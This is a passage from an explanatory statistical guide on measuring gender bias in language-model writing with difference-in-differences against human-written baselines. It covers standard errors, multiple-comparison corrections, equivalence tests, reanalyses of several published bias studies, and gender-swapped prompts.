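Having the model write ten articles per headline reduces the randomness from generating text, but it doesn't add headlines or human articles. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, averaging two answers to each question cuts the squared standard error by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty. Counting the ten articles as independent documents would make the interval too narrow. Miller also advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, because this changes the behaviour under study.

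The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. Suppose that rewording the instruction typically moves the true DiD by 0.03. For independent sentences and a single prompt, the standard error is then √(0.018² + 0.03²), or 0.035, and the interval is −0.018 to 0.118. Ten times as much text would reduce the standard error only to 0.031, while dividing the original amount of text among five prompts would reduce it to 0.022.

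Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors for language-model scores in tests of safety and political ideology were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for choices such as the prompt and the scoring model. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on a single set-up.

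In the safety test, the choice of scoring model mattered far more than the prompt's wording. Using three prompts and three scoring models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Scoring errors common to all four cells cancel in a DiD, but other scoring errors don't, so it is still worth using several scoring models.

Text from one version of a model, however much there is, can't show how the next version will behave. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) states that its intervals apply to the exact model and settings studied, and that wider conclusions require repeating the experiment with other models and prompts. The human baseline needs a similar statement. *MuSeToM* had only three human evaluations, and its intervals account for the choice of stories but not for differences among people in general. If a few journalists wrote most of the human articles,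 the analyst should resample journalists rather than articles, or say that the result applies only to those writers.

### Significant in one source but not in the other

If separate tests find that the model's gap is significant and the human gap is not, that does not show that the model is more biased than people, though concluding so is a common mistake. The running example illustrates this mistake when the correlation within biographies is 0.2.

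| | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gap | 0.09 | 0.021 | 0.00002 |
| Human gap | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| DiD | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.09 |

The model's gap is highly significant and the human gap is not, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Only that difference, shown in the last row, tests whether the model differs from people.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern's 2006 paper on this mistake is titled *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *The significance of significance testing* (2012), explains that the problem is not limited to p-values just above and below 5%. Gelman's post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first result and consider the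 second strong evidence, but the two estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.28.

Pervez and Titus (2024) made this mistake in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, a study of scientific abstracts. They had three models rewrite abstracts by 418 all-female and 946 all-male teams or single authors, and used word-counting software to measure 33 features of the text, such as words about conflict or curiosity. For each feature, they tested whether abstracts by women differed from abstracts by men, separately for the originals and for each model's versions.

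Words about conflict were more common in women's abstracts. The t-statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, was 1.95 in absolute value for the originals and 2.53 for the versions by Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so Pervez and Titus described the gap as becoming significant in the models' text. They said the same of words about curiosity, which were more common in men's abstracts and had t-statistics of 1.06 and 3.75.

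The published figures allow a rough test of the differences. Each model rewrote the same abstracts, so the data are paired, and the correlation r between the original and rewritten scores matters. If the scores are about equally spread out in both versions, the test statistic for the DiD is:

(model's t − human t) / √(2(1 − r))

For conflict, r is 0.82 and the test statistic is about 1.0 in absolute value, with a p-value of 0.33. For curiosity, r is 0.74 and the test statistic is 3.7, with a p-value of 0.0002. Claude therefore probably widened the gap in curiosity, but there is little evidence that it did so for conflict. The separate tests were misleading because they looked the same for both features. Ignoring the pairing would also have been misleading, because it would have raised the p-value for curiosity to 0.06.

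### A t-statistic is not the size of a gap

Pervez and Titus also report that women used "5.86 times more words" than men, but 5.86 is the size of the t-statistic for word count. If men's abstracts averaged 150 words, a ratio of 5.86 would mean that women's averaged nearly 900.

A t-statistic grows with the amount of data even if the gap stays the same. Multiplying the t-statistic by √(1/418 + 1/946), which is 0.059 for these groups, gives an effect size of 0.34, so women's abstracts were longer by about a third of a standard deviation. The study's claims that men were "approximately five times more polite" and used about twice as many words about risk contain the same error.

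The same conversion gives approximate results for the study's measure of tone, which is higher for more positive text. Each gap is the score for women minus the score for men, in standard deviations.

| Source | Gap in tone | DiD | p-value of the DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | −0.23 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.10 | +0.13 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.14 | +0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large | −0.14 | +0.09 | 0.045 |

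Women's original abstracts were less positive than men's, and all three models narrowed the gap.

A small p-value doesn't mean that a difference is large either. With 200,000 independent sentences per cell instead of 2,000, a DiD of 0.005 would have the same p-value as the 0.05 in the running example. A DiD of 0.005 is equivalent to changing "She was good" to "She was great" in about one sentence in 36. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) reports a difference in success rates of 0.011, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.022, and sensibly calls it small although the interval excludes zero.

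### When p is large

As with placebo checks, a large p-value may mean only that the study was too small to detect a preference. To argue that a preference is negligible, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which tests for evidence against the hypothesis that the preference is large enough to matter.

The analyst first decides how large a DiD must be to matter, for example 0.04. The usual equivalence test then checks separately whether the data rule out a DiD of +0.04 or more and a DiD of −0.04 or less, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.04 and +0.04.

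Suppose the measured DiD is 0.005. If the sentences are independent, the 90% interval is −0.024 to 0.034, so the analyst can conclude that any preference is smaller than 0.04. If sentences from the same biography have a correlation of 0.2, the interval is −0.044 to 0.054, which is too wide for that conclusion. The ordinary p-values are 0.78 and 0.87, so the p-value is larger in the case where the analyst can't rule out a preference that matters.

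The analyst must choose the limit before seeing the results, because a generous enough limit would make almost any result count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance and, as a placebo check, compares two samples from the same model.

### How much text a DiD needs

A DiD needs about four times as much text as a single gap for the same precision. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ and N independent sentences are split equally between two cells, the gap has a standard error of 2σ/√N. A DiD with the same N combines four averages instead of two, each from half as many sentences, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so if σ is 0.40, a gap has a standard error of 0.018 with 2,000 sentences, while a DiD needs 8,000 to match it.

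Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the true effect has a given size. A study has 80% power at the 5% level when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. In the running example, that is 0.05 if the sentences are independent and 0.084 if the correlation within biographies is 0.2. In the second case, detecting a true DiD of 0.05 with 80% power would require 560 biographies per cell instead of 200.

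With only 200, the power would be about 39%. An estimate would also have to be at least 0.059 to be significant in the positive direction, so every significant positive estimate would be larger than the true value of 0.05. This is one reason to be cautious about a striking result from a small study.

Model text is usually much cheaper than human text, but generating more of it has limited value. If the model wrote an unlimited number of biographies and the human sample stayed at 200 per cell, the standard error would fall from 0.030 to 0.021, which is the standard error of the human gap alone.

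### Testing several models

An analyst who tests 20 models that have no preference should expect one result to be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one such result is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the three models in the tone table, this gives 0.05 / 3, or 0.017, and only Claude's p-value of 0.002 is below it. Holm's method is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 3, the next with 0.05 / 2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. Gemini's p-value, 0.027 before rounding, is above 0.025, so again only Claude's result is significant.

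The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, called the false-discovery rate, whereas Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of making any false finding. For three tests at a rate of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and all three models pass. This method suits a broad search for models worth closer study, but Bonferroni or Holm is safer for a public claim that a particular model is biased.

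Corrections for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the analyst made, not just those in the final table. Pervez and Titus measured 33 features for three models, which makes 99 possible DiDs. The Bonferroni threshold for all 99 is 0.0005. Claude's result for curiosity is still significant at that threshold, but its result for tone is not.

Confidence intervals can be corrected as well, and are then called simultaneous intervals. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares four models and uses the 0.625th and 99.375th percentiles of the bootstrap results instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. Each interval then has a 1.25% chance of missing its true value, so the chance that any of the four does is at most about 5%.

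### The shared human baseline

When several models are compared with the same human baseline, the errors in their DiDs are correlated. If the human gap in the sample is 0.02 too low by chance, that makes every model's DiD 0.02 too high. Half of the squared standard error of each DiD comes from the human gap when the cells are independent and equally large, so the DiDs of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. Ten models with positive DiDs are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be.

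Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when errors are correlated. The false-discovery rate needs more care because it is an average over many possible studies, so in a single study with a human-written sample that happens to be unrepresentative, most of the significant results could be false.

The human baseline cancels when the analyst compares two models:

(gap A − human gap) − (gap B − human gap) = gap A − gap B

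Suppose model A has a DiD of 0.05 and model B has a DiD of zero, each with a standard error of 0.018. The difference between them also has a standard error of 0.018, because the human baseline cancels and leaves only the four cells of model text. Its p-value is 0.005. Treating the two DiDs as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.025 and a p-value of 0.048. Any bias in the human baseline also cancels, including bias from a poor match of topics, so an analyst who only wants to know which of two models is more favourable to women doesn't need human text.

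If the models wrote from the same headlines, the comparison should also pair their results by headline. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) pairs results by writing task, keeping all six models' results together whenever it resamples a task. For DiDs, the analyst should resample headlines, keeping each one with its human article and every model's version. The bootstrap then accounts for the shared baseline automatically.

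### A published table of DiDs

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is a useful example of how to report DiDs, although it is about probability estimates, not gender. Four models answered questions whose correct probabilities were known. The prompts gave the relevant figures as either percentages or frequencies, and the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100 or on a shorter one.

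Replacing the 0–100 scale with a 0–15 scale raised the average error by 6.80 percentage points when the prompts used percentages and by 11.50 points when they used frequencies. The DiD is 4.70 points, with a simultaneous 95% interval of −0.03 to 10.19 and a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.018. The interval includes zero, but the p-value is below 0.05.

Jhang explains that the confidence interval and the p-value use different corrections. The table has six comparisons of this error, and the interval uses a Bonferroni correction for all six. Holm's method multiplies the fifth-smallest of six p-values by only 2, so the unadjusted value was 0.009. Bonferroni would multiply it by 6, giving 0.054, which agrees with the interval. There is reasonable evidence that the scale matters more with frequencies, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, partly because the study used only 16 scenarios.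 Readers can work this out when a paper reports the two separate changes, the interval, and the type of correction.

Another DiD in the same table is significant because one of the rates had little room to fall. When the prompts used percentages, models repeated a number from the prompt 31.25% of the time, and the shorter 0–13 scale reduced this to 0.78%. When the prompts used frequencies, the rate fell from 5.47% to zero. The DiD is 25 points, with an interval of 17 to 32, but the rate with frequencies could not have fallen by more than 5.47 points. The narrow interval does not show whether percentage points are a sensible scale for this comparison.

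### A noise floor for many comparisons

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) shows how to report many comparisons. The study measured how strongly ten models preferred stereotyped sentences to counter-stereotyped ones in English and seven other languages. Every model scored lower in each of the other languages than in English, a total of 70 comparisons. The average difference was 0.030 in Hindi and 0.007 in Spanish.

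Kumar reworded the English sentences and scored them again to find out how large a difference could arise without a change of language. The typical change in a model's average was 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. The Spanish difference is no larger than this, while the Hindi difference is nearly four times the noise floor.

Kumar then ran a permutation test for each of the 70 combinations, randomly flipping the signs of the changes in individual items. With the false-discovery rate limited to 5%, 28 of the 70 drops were significant, while none of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English was. Kumar also added shifts of known size to the reworded data. The procedure detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. The 42 nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Kumar also warns that the significant results probably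 overstate the true drops.

The models' noise floors also moved together. Translating the English into German and back changed the typical model's average by 0.030 on a subset of 92 items, compared with 0.002 on the full set. All ten models had scored the same unusual items, so their agreement did not make the larger figure more reliable. Kumar also averaged each item's change over all ten models and tested those averages, to avoid counting the models as independent evidence. Hindi, Swahili and Korean still showed clear drops beyond the effect of rewording, but Spanish did not.

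For a DiD, the placebo check with a second set of human texts could provide the noise floor, which the analyst could show in the same table as the models' results. The sign of each DiD matters because a table of absolute values can make a group of models with no preference look slightly biased. If every model's true DiD were zero and the standard error were 0.018, the average absolute value of the measured DiDs would still be about 0.014.

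## What have comparisons with human text found, and how much depends on the text chosen?

No published study appears to report a difference-in-differences of sentence sentiment against human writing, so the evidence comes from studies of related measures. Some of these studies report all four averages, so readers can do the final subtraction themselves. The results differ in direction, and several would change if the human text were different.

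### Short stories written for Reddit

The closest match comes from fiction. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, used about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas that others post. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write about two stories per idea, and told it to write for Reddit users and try to win their upvotes. This produced 206,226 model stories to compare with 272,600 human ones. The human stories date from 2018 or earlier, so no chatbot helped write them, though GPT-3.5 may have trained on some of them.

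The researchers scored each story's protagonist instead of its sentences. A program picked the most-mentioned character and inferred gender from the pronouns. Another program, COMET, generated short phrases about the character's implied traits. The researchers rated the words in those phrases from negative to positive, averaged the ratings, and expressed the average in standard deviations across all the stories.

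| | Men | Women | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | −0.43 | −0.38 | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5's stories | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| Change from human to model | +0.77 | +0.85 | +0.08 |

People portrayed female protagonists slightly more positively than male ones, and GPT-3.5 did so by a wider margin. The DiD is +0.08 standard deviations, with a rounding error of up to 0.02.

Huang and colleagues tested each gap separately and did not test the difference between them (the DiD), but their results allow a rough interval for it. They report that the human gap of 0.05 is significant at p < 0.001, which requires a standard error of about 0.015 or less. If GPT-3.5 has at least as many stories per cell as the human baseline, the standard error of the DiD is below 0.02, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.12 or narrower. This calculation treats the stories as independent, but several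 share each prompt, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

GPT-3.5's stories were also far more positive about protagonists of both genders. That overall increase is about ten times the DiD, so a different scale could shrink or reverse the result. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which of two scores is higher. If the scores in each cell follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen female protagonist scores above a randomly chosen male one 51.4% of the time in the human stories and 55.2% in GPT-3.5's. The scale alone therefore probably doesn't explain the wider gap.

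Differences in plot might affect the comparison. When a prompt was about a woman or a man, GPT-3.5 usually kept that gender for the protagonist, while people switched more often. The female protagonists written by GPT-3.5 and by people therefore come from different mixtures of prompts, and only a DiD within prompts would remove the effect.

The study also measured five other qualities of the protagonists, which put the positive result in context.

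| Quality | Human gap | GPT-3.5's gap | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Control | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

All six gender gaps run in the same direction in GPT-3.5's stories as in human ones, which fits Huang and colleagues' conclusion that people and GPT-3.5 have similar biases. But GPT-3.5's gaps are all larger, although rounding could account for the difference in control. Its heroines are more pleasant than its heroes, less powerful, and more often described by their looks, all by wider margins than in human stories. An analyst who measured only positivity would report that GPT-3.5 favours women.

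The researchers also split the human stories for each prompt into two groups and found that the groups were much closer to each other than to GPT-3.5's stories. They compared portrayals in general. Repeating the comparison separately for male and female protagonists would give a placebo DiD, which would show how easily two groups of human writers could differ by 0.08.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) compared short stories people wrote with predictive text suggestions from a language model against a baseline of stories written without them. In the scenario about a student, sentiment towards male and female characters differed significantly with suggestions (t = 2.52, adjusted p = 0.046) but not without them (t = −0.07, adjusted p = 0.96).

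These separate tests don't show that the suggestions caused the difference. Assuming each set of stories had equal numbers of male and female characters, the gap is about 0.27 standard deviations with suggestions and 0.02 in the opposite direction without them. The DiD is then 0.29, with a standard error of 0.26 and a p-value of about 0.26. Only about 74 stories had no suggestions, so the study had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect.

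### News articles from the same headlines

The news study by Fang and colleagues has better data for a sentiment DiD than either study of fiction, because it scored individual sentences about women and men and had a human original for every generated article. But its published score is only the size of the larger change in tone in each article, whether for women or for men, without the direction. The last column of the table gives a separate result, the share of articles in which the model's sentences about women were more negative than the journalist's.

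| Model | Score | 95% interval | More negative about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.1396 | 0.1356 to 0.1436 | 45.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.1399 | 0.1354 to 0.1444 | 39.5% |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1416 | 0.1371 to 0.1461 | 41.8% |
| Grover | 0.1483 | 0.1447 to 0.1518 | 42.6% |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.1487 | 0.1437 to 0.1537 | 40.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.1549 | 0.1492 to 0.1605 | 48.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1701 | 0.1655 to 0.1748 | 51.3% |

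These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The narrow intervals show that GPT-2's tone differed more from the journalists' than ChatGPT's did, but they can't show that any model treated women and men differently.

One reason is that the score includes changes in tone that apply to everyone. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), sentences had an average VADER score of 0.135 in human text and 0.260 in text by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. If sentiment rose by that much for both genders, the DiD would not change, but the news study's score would be at least 0.125.

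Another reason is that ordinary variation between articles produces a positive score even when the averages match. Fang and colleagues report that in 80% of the human articles, sentences about women averaged between −0.05 and 0.26. If these averages follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.12, and two human articles chosen at random would differ by 0.14 on average. For articles with sentences about both genders, the larger of the differences for women and men would average about 0.19, if men's scores vary as much as women's and independently of them.

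The seven models scored between 0.14 and 0.17. Scores of this size could therefore arise from comparing unrelated human articles, without any model or gender bias. The calculation is rough, because articles under the same headline should resemble each other more than unrelated ones. A better benchmark would be pairs of human articles about the same event, such as a Reuters report and a New York Times report, scored in the same way.

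The intervals also don't support every comparison between the models. ChatGPT scored only 0.0017 lower than GPT-3-davinci, and if the two scores are treated as independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.6. Fang and colleagues nonetheless attribute the lower score to ChatGPT's training on human feedback.

According to the abstract, every model showed "notable discrimination against females", but the sentiment results in the last column of the table suggest otherwise. The column gives the share of articles in which a model was more negative about women than the journalist, which would be close to 50% if the model were equally likely to be more positive or more negative. The share is significantly below 50% for five of the seven models, and not significantly different from 50% for LLaMA-7B and GPT-2. ChatGPT was more negative in 39.5% of 914 articles. Unless about a fifth of the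 articles were exact ties, it was more positive than the journalist in a larger share.

To support their conclusion, the researchers report the average fall in sentiment across only the articles where it fell, which was 0.132 for ChatGPT. But an average of only the falls has to be negative, and random pairs of human articles would give a similar figure of about 0.14. If ChatGPT's rises were as large as its falls, its sentences about women would be about 0.03 more positive overall than the journalists'. Its sentences about men may have become more positive by the same amount or more, which would make the DiD zero or negative.

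The study's evidence on the number of female words has a similar problem. When the original had at least one female word, between 56% and 74% of the models' versions had a smaller share of female words. The study excluded originals without any female words, where the share could only rise. Excluding them pushes the percentage above half even for a model that, on average, mentions women as often as journalists do.

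The researchers have made their data available, so a DiD could be calculated from the existing scores. This would mean taking the headlines with sentences about both genders in both versions, keeping the signs of the differences, and calculating an interval from the headlines' DiDs.

### Wikipedia sentences about actors

The BOLD study by Dhamala and colleagues published all four cells for regard, which measures how favourably a text portrays someone. The models continued the openings of Wikipedia sentences about actors, and a classifier identified the texts with positive and negative regard. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

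| Source | Positive: men / women | Negative: men / women | DiD, positive | DiD, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8 / 31.1 | 7.4 / 5.8 | | |
| BERT | 23.7 / 22.2 | 3.5 / 2.8 | +5.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-2 | 21.8 / 18.6 | 27.9 / 33.0 | +3.5 | +6.7 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 35.9 / 29.3 | 7.3 / 5.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| CTRL, opinion style | 26.5 / 16.2 | 10.8 / 8.5 | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| CTRL, thought style | 35.1 / 27.6 | 8.8 / 6.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

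CTRL is a model that writes in different styles according to a code at the start of the prompt. All of these models are from 2020 or earlier.

Relative to Wikipedia, GPT-2 shifted positive portrayals towards women by 3.5 points and negative portrayals towards them by 6.7 points. A researcher who counted only positive texts would therefore report a tilt in favour of women, the opposite of the result from negative texts alone. Subtracting the negative share from the positive share in each cell gives a DiD of −3.2 points, a tilt against women.

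The evidence is also stronger for the shift in negative texts than for the shift in positive texts. If the 3,204 prompts were split evenly between the two genders and the texts were independent, the p-values would be about 0.0003 and 0.11, respectively.

Dhamala and colleagues conclude that most of the models had larger social biases than Wikipedia. For regard by gender, this is true only of negative texts, where four of the five sets of model text have a larger gap between genders than Wikipedia, regardless of direction. For positive texts, only CTRL's opinion and thought styles have a larger gap than Wikipedia.

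Across Wikipedia and all the models combined, the sentiment tool VADER marked 17.8% of texts about women and 17.0% of those about men as positive, a difference that could be due to chance. It marked 4.7% of texts about women and 6.9% of those about men as negative. These figures can't provide a DiD because they don't separate Wikipedia's texts from the models'.

### Stories about talking animals

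Some comparisons with human text concern whether women appear at all. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The prompt didn't give the animal's gender, so the writer had to choose a pronoun or avoid one. The human baseline came from a survey by the online magazine *The Pudding*, in which 1,327 people continued the river version of the story. The researchers classified 23,800 stories by the models in the same way as the human ones.

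| Writer | Female | Male | Neither | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (river) | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Six models (river) | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 8% |
| Six models (all settings) | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 (all settings) | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% | 3% |
| OLMo3 (all settings) | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% | 22% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. This figure compares the models' writing in four settings with people's writing in only one, the river. In the river setting alone, the models were 4.8 times less likely to do so, which is still a large difference.

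This difference almost disappears when the male share is subtracted from the female share. In the river stories, the result is −26.4 points for people and −28.8 points for the models, so the difference-in-differences is only −2.4 points. The models wrote about fewer females but also fewer males, and the two changes nearly cancel. The last column of the table, which gives the female share of all gendered animals, shows the change much more clearly.

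The study does formally test a difference between differences, but between species rather than genders. The models avoided gender for 88.6% of cats, while people did so for 52.7%. For dogs, the figures were 35.9% and 43.3%. Relative to people, the models therefore shifted cats towards neutrality by 43.3 points more than dogs. The test across all seven animals was highly significant, so the difference between people and models depends on the species.

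A sentiment DiD would require scoring the stories themselves, and too few of them have female animals to detect a small DiD reliably. Of the river stories with female animals, people wrote roughly 178 and models 167. If story scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error would be about 0.047, so the study could reliably detect only a DiD of about 0.13 or more. The models' female animals were also mostly cats, so a difference in tone could come from how the models write about cats.

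### The choice of human text

The human gap depends on what people write about. The Reddit stories were slightly more positive about women than about men, the RateMyProfessors comments were slightly less positive, and Hoyle and colleagues found no significant difference in digitised books. *Beyond Neutrality* (Andrich, 2025) cites research showing that female politicians often get more negative news coverage than male ones.

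The choice of sections within a single newspaper can change the sign of the DiD. The articles that Fang and colleagues took from The New York Times include 900 about politics and 903 about the arts. If the human gap were −0.04 in politics and +0.06 in the arts, and a model's gap were +0.02 in both, the DiD would be +0.06 in politics and −0.04 in the arts. Weighting the two sections equally would give a negligible +0.01.

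Wan and Chang's comparison of agency found such a reversal in real data. ChatGPT favoured men more than human writers did in reviews of professors, but less in biographies. Both results could be correct, since a model may exaggerate a human bias in one kind of writing and reduce it in another.

The result can also depend on which human dataset is used. In *Man Made Language Models?*, the study of masculine words for people in general, every model was more biased than the human dataset oasst2 but about as biased as another human dataset, oracle. A model based on Llama also seemed fairer than the human texts in how much inclusive and masculine wording it used, though its overall rate of bias was still higher than that of oasst2. A DiD isn't possible here because the study measures a single rate for each source rather than separate scores for women and men.

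When models work in different languages, it is unclear which people should provide the baseline. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) examined the personality traits that models attribute to women and men. On a five-point scale of emotionality, the average gap was 0.33 for models centred on English and 0.08 for models centred on Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If the human gap were 0.20, the English-centred models would exaggerate it and the others would understate it. Claude, an English-centred model, had a gap of 0.41 when working in Korean. Korean speakers seem the natural baseline for judging its effect on Korean readers, but English speakers may be more useful for tracing the gap's source.

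The kind of text also affects how far a model's general tone differs from people's, which matters because a large general shift makes the DiD sensitive to the scale. According to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, studies consistently found AI text more neutral in sentiment than human text but had mixed results on whether it was more positive or more negative. Generated news had less fear and anger than human news, while generated hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, the models wrote fewer neutral sentences than people, contrary to the survey's general pattern.

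The best human baseline depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether a news tool would change how a newspaper portrays women needs articles by that newspaper's journalists. Measuring what training did to a model requires the text it trained on, which developers rarely publish in full. BERT is a partial exception, since it trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The gap in positive regard was −6.7 points for Wikipedia and −1.5 points for BERT, so BERT did not simply reproduce Wikipedia's gap.

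When no single human text is clearly the right baseline, the analyst can report how large the human gap would have to be to change the conclusion. In the Reddit study, GPT-3.5's gap was +0.13, so it favours female protagonists more than people do as long as the human gap is below +0.13, which is 2.6 times the gap in the Reddit stories. That conclusion is fairly safe if other collections of amateur fiction have similar gaps, but nobody seems to have checked.

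### Is human text a fair standard?

The argument for a human baseline is that even fair writing sometimes yields unequal results for men and women. Fang and colleagues give the example of an article about Argentina's men's football team winning the 2022 World Cup, which will probably contain more male words than female ones even if the writer is completely fair. Similarly, a fair account of a woman's victory over a man will usually be more positive about her. Comparing the model's text with a journalist's article about the same event avoids treating such differences as bias.

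The journalists may be biased too. Fang and colleagues chose The New York Times and Reuters for their reputations for accuracy and fairness, but acknowledge that completely unbiased text may not exist. They note that the articles contain far fewer female words than male ones, consistent with the well-established finding that women get less news coverage. In their view, using the newspapers' headlines holds the choice of stories constant, so the comparison measures only how the model presents them. But the journalists' wording could still be biased, and a model that copied a journalist's condescension towards women would get a perfect score.

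The alternative is to require equal treatment regardless of what people do. In a later study, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, two of the same researchers and new co-authors argue for using both standards (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025). They had four models invent profiles of people, including their politics. They use "stereotype bias" for a consistent association between a group and a trait, and "deviation bias" for a departure from a reference, in this case real-world statistics.

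A model can show no gender stereotype and still deviate greatly from the real population. When the prompts gave only a name, three of the models did this, describing most people as liberal, with about equal rates for men and women. The fourth, Command R+, described 24.6% of men and 4.4% of women as conservative. This is a clear association between gender and politics, but it exaggerates reality only if the actual difference between men and women is smaller.

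Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether an association is accurate or biased without a reference, but that a model judged only against a reference can pass while preserving society's inequalities. This is a good reason to report the model's own gap in tone alongside the DiD. Together, the two figures distinguish several outcomes, all of which occur in the studies above.

| Model and measure | Human gap | Model's gap | DiD | What the model did |
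|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, positive portrayal of protagonists | +0.05 SD | +0.13 SD | +0.08 SD | Widened the human gap |
| CTRL in Wikipedia style, positive regard | −6.7 points | −6.6 points | +0.1 points | Copied it |
| BERT, positive regard | −6.7 points | −1.5 points | +5.2 points | Narrowed it |
| GPT-2, negative regard | −1.6 points | +5.1 points | +6.7 points | Reversed it |

CTRL has a DiD close to zero because it reproduced Wikipedia's less favourable treatment of actresses almost exactly. BERT has a much larger DiD because it came closer to treating actors and actresses alike. Ranking the two by the size of the DiD would therefore make BERT appear more biased.

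Whether BERT improved on Wikipedia depends on why Wikipedia's gap exists. If the actors in the sample had won more awards than the actresses, a model that removed the gap would be less accurate. If Wikipedia's editors wrote less favorably about actresses than about actors with similar careers, removing the gap would correct a bias. We can't tell from the four averages which explanation is right, but we could from a test that changes the gender and keeps the career the same.

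In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), people and GPT models wrote stories based on the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue. A quarter of GPT-4's stories included a same-sex relationship, compared with 7.3% of the human ones. This difference would be an error if the aim were to simulate human storytellers, but a success for a developer who wanted more varied stories.

A model can also narrow the gap by avoiding gender. The shares of male and female animals differ by 8.3 percentage points in stories by the open model OLMo3, compared with 26.4 in people's stories, mainly because OLMo3 avoids giving animals a gender. Only 3.2% of its animals are female, compared with 13.4% of people's. Finkley and colleagues argue that this kind of neutrality erases female characters, and they would prefer models to distribute genders more equally. By that standard, the human stories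 are also a poor target, since they have about three male animals for every female one.

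## What can gender-swapped prompts and other baselines show?

When a model writes more warmly about women than about men, a human baseline can't always show whether the reason is gender or the events in the text. A gender-swap test separates the two by giving the model the same prompt twice, once about a woman and once about a man. The test uses no human text, so it can't show whether people would respond to gender in the same way. Analysts can also compare a model's answers with those it gives to reworded prompts, under different instructions, or at an earlier stage of its training.

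### Swapping the gender in a prompt

The test has four steps:

1. Collect prompts about a person, such as "Anna Reed has retired after 30 years as an engineer. Write a tribute to her."
2. Copy each prompt and change only the words that show gender, so that "Anna" becomes "Adam" and "her" becomes "him".
3. Have the model answer both versions many times, because its answers vary by chance.
4. Score the answers, subtract the male version's average from the female version's, and average these gaps over all the prompts.

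With gender-swapped prompts, every event happens to both a woman and a man. If most award headlines were originally about women, the swap adds the same headlines about men. The model may still generate happier details for one gender, but that difference is a response to gender, so the test should count it.

In the running example, the model's gap was 0.09 and the human gap was 0.04. Suppose the model's gap falls to 0.06 when the headlines are swapped, because 0.03 of it came from women appearing in better news. If the same news also accounts for 0.03 of the human gap, only 0.01 comes from how people write about women and men. The DiD is then 0.05 with or without the effect of the news (0.09 − 0.04 or 0.06 − 0.01). But subtracting the original human gap from the model's swapped gap gives 0.06 − 0.04, or 0.02, which is too low because the effect of the news has been removed only from the model's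 side.

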